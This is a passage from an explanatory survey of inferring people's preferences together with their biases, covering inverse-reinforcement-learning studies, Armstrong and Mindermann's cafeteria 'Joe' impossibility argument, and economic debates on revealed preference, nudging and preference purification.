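In both studies, the observer knew what the person wanted and inferred only her limits. This is much easier than Evans and colleagues' problem, in which the observer must infer the utilities too.

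### Learning the biases from data

All of these methods need a list of possible biases, and if one is missing, the observer can infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer whose list includes only hyperbolic discounting may conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night.

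Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's utility function into behaviour, including all her biases and limits. The network took a map and a set of utilities and predicted the person's moves. If the utilities were known, the researchers could adjust the network until its predictions matched her behaviour. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the utilities to explain her behaviour on other maps.

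Behaviour alone can't determine both a person's preferences and their biases. For example, a planner that seeks the worst outcome under reversed utilities makes the same moves as one that seeks the best outcome under the true ones. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar maps. They also needed a second assumption, and tried two. In one version, the observer was given the utilities for 7,000 of 8,000 maps. In the other, it was given none, but assumed that the person was close to optimal and started from a network trained to imitate perfect planning.

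They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated walker, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without noise. The score is the utility someone would get by planning perfectly with the inferred utilities, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the observer treats the planner | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes softmax noise | 80% |
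| Learns it from maps with known utilities | 90% |
| Learns it together with the utilities, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Learns it together with the utilities, without that starting point | 3% |

The last version predicted behaviour best, even though it was almost useless for inferring preferences. On new maps, it correctly predicted 72% of an unbiased walker's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

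Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic about learning biases with the networks of the time. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning, the score for an unbiased walker rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also scored 88% to 99% for biased walkers without noise, even though it ignored their biases. They concluded that using an approximate network lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. But the exact calculation scored only 9% for some noisy walkers and averaged 72% across all 12 kinds, well below both successful learning methods. Their conclusion therefore applies mainly to people who choose consistently, and more accurate networks would weaken it. An observer could also usually score well on these maps by finding the best location, without getting the other utilities right.

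### People who are still learning

The assumption that a person always plans in the same way fails for someone who is still learning what she likes. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can infer about such a person when she finds out how much she enjoys each choice but the observer sees only the choices.

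They first assumed only that she has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that the average gap between what she gets and what the best single option would have given her shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by always guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 and her choices over 10,000 films fall short of the best single option by 100 units in total, the observer's guesses fall short by at most 101.

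But the observer can't count on learning anything else. Suppose the person watches only thrillers from the start. She has no regret whether she likes thrillers best or likes every genre equally, so the observer can't tell these cases apart by any method, however long the observation lasts.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered someone whose mistakes are more informative. She follows the softmax rule, using estimated utilities that gradually approach the true ones. The observer can then recover all her utilities, up to an arbitrary constant, from how often she chooses each option. Her early choices distort the observer's estimate, but their effect shrinks over time.

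For example, suppose a viewer gets 1 unit more from thrillers than from comedies, and α is 1. During her first 100 films she thinks the two are equally good, then she learns the truth and watches thrillers 73% of the time. After 1,000 films, the observer estimates the difference at 0.89, and after 10,000 at 0.99. The observer has to know α, and the guarantee depends on the viewer's estimates becoming correct. It doesn't cover a naive gym member who keeps expecting to go more often, or a smoker who never learns how dangerous cigarettes are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the softmax rule doesn't capture the limits of human thinking, since a person would need perfect estimates of her utilities to follow it exactly.

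### The demands of joint inference

Each additional unknown makes joint inference much harder to compute. Evans and colleagues tried every combination on a grid of possible values. With ten values for each unknown, six unknowns give a million combinations and seven give ten million. The observer has to work out how a person matching each combination would plan.

The plans also become harder to compute as the world gets more detailed. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe a situation. Six variables with ten levels each give a million states. If any state could lead to any other and there were five possible actions, a single round of the simplest standard method would take around five trillion operations, and the method needs many rounds. Neural networks and random sampling can reduce this work by giving approximate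 answers. The study of Google Maps routes, the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, made the problem manageable at that scale without modelling drivers' biases.

The evidence for joint inference also comes mostly from simple, artificial settings. Evans and colleagues used invented walkers, while Shah's, Banerjee's and Zhu's groups used simulated ones. Researchers can therefore compare the inferred utilities or biases with the true ones. But the simulated people usually had only the kinds of limits that the observer's model allowed for, while real people may be tempted, forgetful and misinformed at the same time.

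Leaving out one of these possibilities can change the answer. The calculation for the smoker assumed that she fully believed the warning. If she took it to mean 2 extra units of harm instead of 3, the same three smoking rates imply that β is 0.75, the immediate pleasure is 12 and the later harm is about 13.3. Without present bias, a cigarette would then be worth about −1.3 to her instead of −2, and her present bias would be half as strong as first calculated.

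## Why choices alone cannot fix a person's preferences

Every method of inferring preferences and biases together begins with an assumption about how people choose, such as a list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data on behaviour can't replace such assumptions.

### Five readings of one customer

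Suppose customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. One customer, Joe, takes the cake when the cake is in front and the fruit when the fruit is in front. The cafeteria's director has to put one of the two foods in front, and she wants Joe to have the one he prefers.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Joe's behaviour π is a complete list of what he would do in every situation. His planner p turns his utility function U into that behaviour:

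p(U) = π

The director can observe only π. Here are five combinations of planner and utilities that produce it.

| Reading of Joe | His utilities | His planner | What the director should put in front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Front dish 1, back dish 0 | Takes the dish with the highest utility | Either, since he always gets what he wants |
| Anti-rational | Front dish −1, back dish 0 | Takes the dish with the lowest utility | Neither helps, since he always takes what he wants less |
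| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes the front dish by rote | Either, since he wants nothing |
| Distracted fruit lover | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Adds 2 to the front dish, then takes the highest | Fruit |
| Distracted cake lover | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Adds 2 to the front dish, then takes the highest | Cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings, which they can construct for any behaviour. The two distracted readings are closer to what most people would say about Joe, but all five predict exactly the same choices.

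Joe's behaviour is consistent with every possible utility function. Suppose he wants only to go hungry. A planner that always takes the front dish, whatever his utilities, would still produce his behaviour. The same planner works with any other utilities, so his behaviour doesn't rule any of them out. This proof requires no special conditions.

Watching Joe for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the director knows what Joe would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. This makes the problem worse than the more familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Not knowing the scale of Joe's utilities is harmless, and if the director knew that Joe was rational, watching him in enough different environments would reveal everything else about them.

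Acting for someone without knowing their utilities can go badly. Suppose the director hands Joe one of two dishes. He values one at 1 and the other at −1, but she doesn't know which is which. If she gives him the wrong dish, he loses 2 units compared with the right one. If she tosses a coin, his expected loss is 1 whichever he prefers, and she can't guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an ignorant helper does, some utility function makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

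How we read a person's behaviour also determines what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that someone "overrides" a person's preferences by putting him in a situation where his behaviour serves those preferences badly. Putting the cake in front overrides the preferences of a distracted fruit lover, but helps a distracted cake lover.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and a common remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that writes down its planner and utilities. They found that this doesn't favour the sensible readings:

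1. Anyone who has a planner and a utility function can get the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The indifferent reading consists of that program plus an instruction to ignore utilities, which are all 0. The rational reading consists of the same program plus an instruction to give utility 1 to whatever the person does, give 0 to everything else, and take the highest.
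3. Both are therefore about as short as any reading that fits.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Joe does is a million bits long, and each extra instruction takes 100 bits. No reading that fits his behaviour can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the reading in which he is indifferent to every outcome takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

Reversing the sign of both the utilities and the planner adds just as little to the description, only two minus signs. If we negate the fruit lover's utilities and have his planner negate them again before using them, his behaviour doesn't change. Under this new reading, he hates fruit and reliably acts against his own wishes.

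These results about length depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the fruit lover is a single 0 and the code for every other reading is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the extra instructions are short. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but the assumption is mild. In most ordinary languages, for example, finding the highest utility takes only a short loop.

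However, two readings of about the same length can differ greatly in probability. A common way to turn length into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit, so a reading that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable. An observer who trusted one language completely might then get a clear answer. But another reasonable language could reverse a ten-bit difference, so that difference would be a poor reason to decide that Joe loves fruit rather than hates it.

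Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible reading is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they only argue for this and call it a conjecture. A sensible reading has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to include a judgement about what is rational, which people disagree about both between and within cultures. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple formula that extracts preferences from behaviour, but nobody has found one.

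This part of the case is weaker. The sensible reading is complicated, but so is Joe's behaviour. If a mind with wants and biases produces that behaviour, describing the mind might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The indifferent reading would then have to contain the sensible one, which would make it slightly longer. A defender of the conjecture can reply that a description of Joe's mind wouldn't identify which parts are wants and which are biases, and that adding this takes more information. It is hard to say who is right without knowing how minds work. But the problem of reversed signs remains either way, because its proof doesn't use the conjecture.

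Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent reading, since that reading runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Requiring the planner and the utilities to be equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate readings, but a mixture that used the indifferent reading in some situations and the rational one in others could still meet that requirement.

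### What could break the tie

These results assume that the observer sees only behaviour and knows nothing about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" to infer preferences, not that the task is hopeless. These are assumptions about the planner or the utilities that observation alone can't supply. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Some normative assumptions require much more of a value judgment than others.

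People already make such assumptions whenever they guess what someone else wants, and their guesses often agree. The most basic assumption is probably that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, which rules out the anti-rational reading of Joe. This assumption is hardly a value judgment, because it is hard to say what it would mean for someone to want a thing he always avoided when he could have it.

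But assuming that people are nearly rational favours the reading in which Joe likes dishes at the front. To reject that reading, we have to assume that he doesn't care where a dish is placed. Assuming that position doesn't matter is plausible for cake, but it would be wrong for someone choosing a seat at a concert. Even then, we would not know whether Joe prefers cake or fruit.

Joe could tell us what he prefers, for example by saying at three o'clock that he wishes he had taken the fruit. But under the theorem, speech is just more behaviour, and a planner could produce those words whatever Joe wanted. To rely on them, we have to assume that he is sincere and knows his own mind, which are assumptions about facts. Deciding that Joe at three o'clock has more authority than Joe at noon is a value judgment.

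Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment that makes this decision harder. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose a free snack to eat a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, whatever time it would arrive. If hunger distorts what people want for next week, a full stomach may distort what Joe thinks about the cake he has just eaten.

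Psychology might help by showing how a person chose. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand, in which case she judges his hand from his behaviour and calls if her own chances are below a half. Her choice is the same either way. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell what she wanted, but only if they knew which part of it represented her chance of winning. Identifying that part is easy in a well-labelled computer program but very hard in a brain.

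An eye tracker might show that Joe never looks at the back of the counter. We could establish that without a view about what is good for him, but we would need one to call it a fault, because he may have learned that both dishes are fine and that looking further isn't worth the effort.

The director could also see what Joe chooses under better conditions, for example from a printed menu with accurate information and plenty of time. How much of a value judgment this involves depends on what she changes. If Joe wrongly believes that the cake contains no sugar, he would presumably want to know, and few people would object to telling him. Asking him to choose at breakfast is more contentious, because he would be less hungry for cake then, and hunger may be a good reason to eat it.

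### Counting only choices that are not mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they judge which policies make people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base these judgments directly on choices, without looking for preferences behind them. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that can affect a choice but that whoever is judging the policy treats as irrelevant to how good the outcome is. In a cafeteria, the dishes are the options and their order is an ancillary condition. They count one option as better for a person than another if he never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

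Joe sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit, so neither is better by this rule. But if he never takes the stale sandwich when he could have cake or fruit, both are better than the sandwich. Now suppose he would pay up to 20 cents extra for whichever dish is in front. If the cake costs 50 cents more than the fruit, he takes the fruit in either layout, so at those prices the fruit is better for him. The less the display affects him, the more often the rule can rank two dishes. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the rule approaches the standard method of revealed preference as such inconsistencies shrink.

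They also proved that the rule never produces a circular ranking. If cake were better than fruit, fruit better than the sandwich and the sandwich better than cake, Joe could never choose any of the three when all were on offer, so this can't happen as long as he always chooses something. Any other ranking that never contradicts a person's choices ranks fewer options than this one.

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices in which the person misunderstood what was available. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of cars coming from the right, even though they don't want to be hit. They count a choice as a mistake if the person made it while misperceiving the options and chooses differently when perceiving them correctly. Suppose Joe takes the cake when the fruit is at the back and he doesn't notice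 it, but takes the fruit when the cake is at the back and he does notice it. The director can then ignore the days when he took the cake and conclude that fruit is better for him.

This approach is cautious, and its best feature is that anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see which choices were left out and why. Its main difficulty is that it often gives no answer when the director most needs one. If Joe sees both dishes and still takes the front one, there are no choices to leave out, and she can't use the rule to decide which dish to put in front.

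She could ask him which of his choices should count, but his answer would be another choice, made under conditions of its own. If it conflicted with other answers, she would have to ask which of those should count, and so on without end. She also cannot go by what he chooses most often. If the cake has been in front on most days, she would only be endorsing the existing layout.

Bernheim and Rangel never claim to recover a utility function, so the impossibility result doesn't refute them. But they assume that a person's choices deserve respect when that person understands the options. Under the anti-rational reading of Joe, respecting his choices would be the worst thing to do. Their rule therefore also depends on a normative assumption, though one that most people would accept.

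### Better off, as judged by themselves

The cafeteria example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how options appear to steer people towards better choices without removing any options. Their aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If Joe would take the fruit under those conditions, the director should put the fruit in front, and Joe can still choose the cake.

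Their best argument is that the director can't stay neutral. Some food has to be in front, and she can't just give people what they would choose without her influence, because their choices depend on the order. Often she will also have a good idea of what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguishes three kinds of case. In two of them, the customer's own judgment supports putting the fruit in front. Some customers already have a clear preference, such as one who came in for fruit and can't find it. Others have a problem with self-control, such as one who is trying to give up cake.

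In the remaining cases, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself creates the preference. Joe may be glad he ate whichever was in front that day, the fruit or the cake. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of a woman whom a default rule enrols in a cheap health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but she would have been just as satisfied with a more expensive plan if that had been the default.

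This is the main difficulty with the standard, because here the person approves of whatever the director does. Sunstein suggests that in such cases we might study people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people typically choose when they have to choose actively. If most informed customers choose fruit, the director has a reason to put it in front, but she is then relying on other customers' judgments, or on a theory of what is good for people, rather than on Joe's own judgment. Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves", and that it would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one.

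### Whether there is a rational agent to recover

Infante and colleagues raise the deeper objection that Joe may have no hidden preference between cake and fruit. They call it "preference purification" when someone tries to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. In their view, this treats the person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them.

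To test this picture, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't work out from these facts alone how to weigh health against enjoyment, and possibly no amount of reasoning would settle it. He still feels drawn to whichever dish is in front. If he takes it, he makes no error, so even a perfect reasoner's choice could depend on the display.

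The completeness axiom requires a rational person to have a complete ranking, but imposing it on SuperReasoner would not reveal a preference that Joe already has. SuperReasoner, who is imaginary, would have to pick a ranking arbitrarily.

Infante and colleagues add that rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as mistakes do. Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists often contrast with fast, automatic thinking. But reflective thinking probably evolved later, to support automatic thinking, and we have no particular reason to expect it to contain a full set of consistent preferences.

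Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way for a doctor to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments, remove the probability weighting and loss aversion, and use what remained to decide. This treats the weighting as an error. But people who make the choices in the Allais paradox have just read the true probabilities and could repeat them correctly if asked. Although they choose as an expected utility maximiser with false beliefs about the probabilities would, that doesn't show that they reason that way.

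The objection has limits, some of which Infante and colleagues accept. When several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, it is reasonable to say that a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. Cake and fruit have no such ranking. The SuperReasoner story also shows only that reasoning *might* leave the question open. If Joe cares much more about his health than about dessert, reasoning could settle it.

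Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Suppose Joe thinks that health matters most at lunch and that the position of a dish is irrelevant. We can say that taking the cake fits badly with his other attitudes without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. This answer works well when his other attitudes clearly favour one option, but it doesn't help the director when they don't.

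Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for purified preferences, which they call "regularisation". A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient needs a consistent ranking, and can construct one from inconsistent answers without claiming that the patient had it all along. The director could likewise plan her counter as if Joe preferred fruit, but she should then admit that she had chosen the ranking herself.

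### Opportunity instead of preference

Sugden would rather judge policies without referring to preferences. *Taking psychology seriously* describes his "opportunity criterion", under which having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not that person's choices reveal consistent preferences. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit is therefore better for Joe than one that offers only fruit. We don't need to know which he would take or why, so it doesn't matter that we can't infer his utilities.

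The best case for this approach is that the right question depends on who is asking. A benevolent director would ask what is good for Joe, but if public officials are agents of the citizens, they should ask what citizens would want from them. People who know that their choices depend on the display might still want others to respect those choices. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden therefore defends putting opportunity before welfare.

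The criterion doesn't help much with the director's original problem, because both layouts offer the same dishes. It also doesn't help much when a change adds one option and removes another. If the director replaces the cake with yoghurt, counting dishes doesn't tell us whether Joe is better off. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction, but says it still takes too little from psychology.

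People who foresee their own temptation are another hard case. Suppose Joe asks the director every morning to keep the cake in the kitchen, then asks for cake every day at noon. Keeping it there would honour his morning request but leave him with fewer opportunities at noon. Sugden treats Joe as a "continuing person" made up of the selves who act at each moment, and argues that competitive markets serve this person well because entrepreneurs try to anticipate what those selves will want. On that view, someone should sell Joe his cake, which gives his choice at noon more weight than the one he made in the morning.
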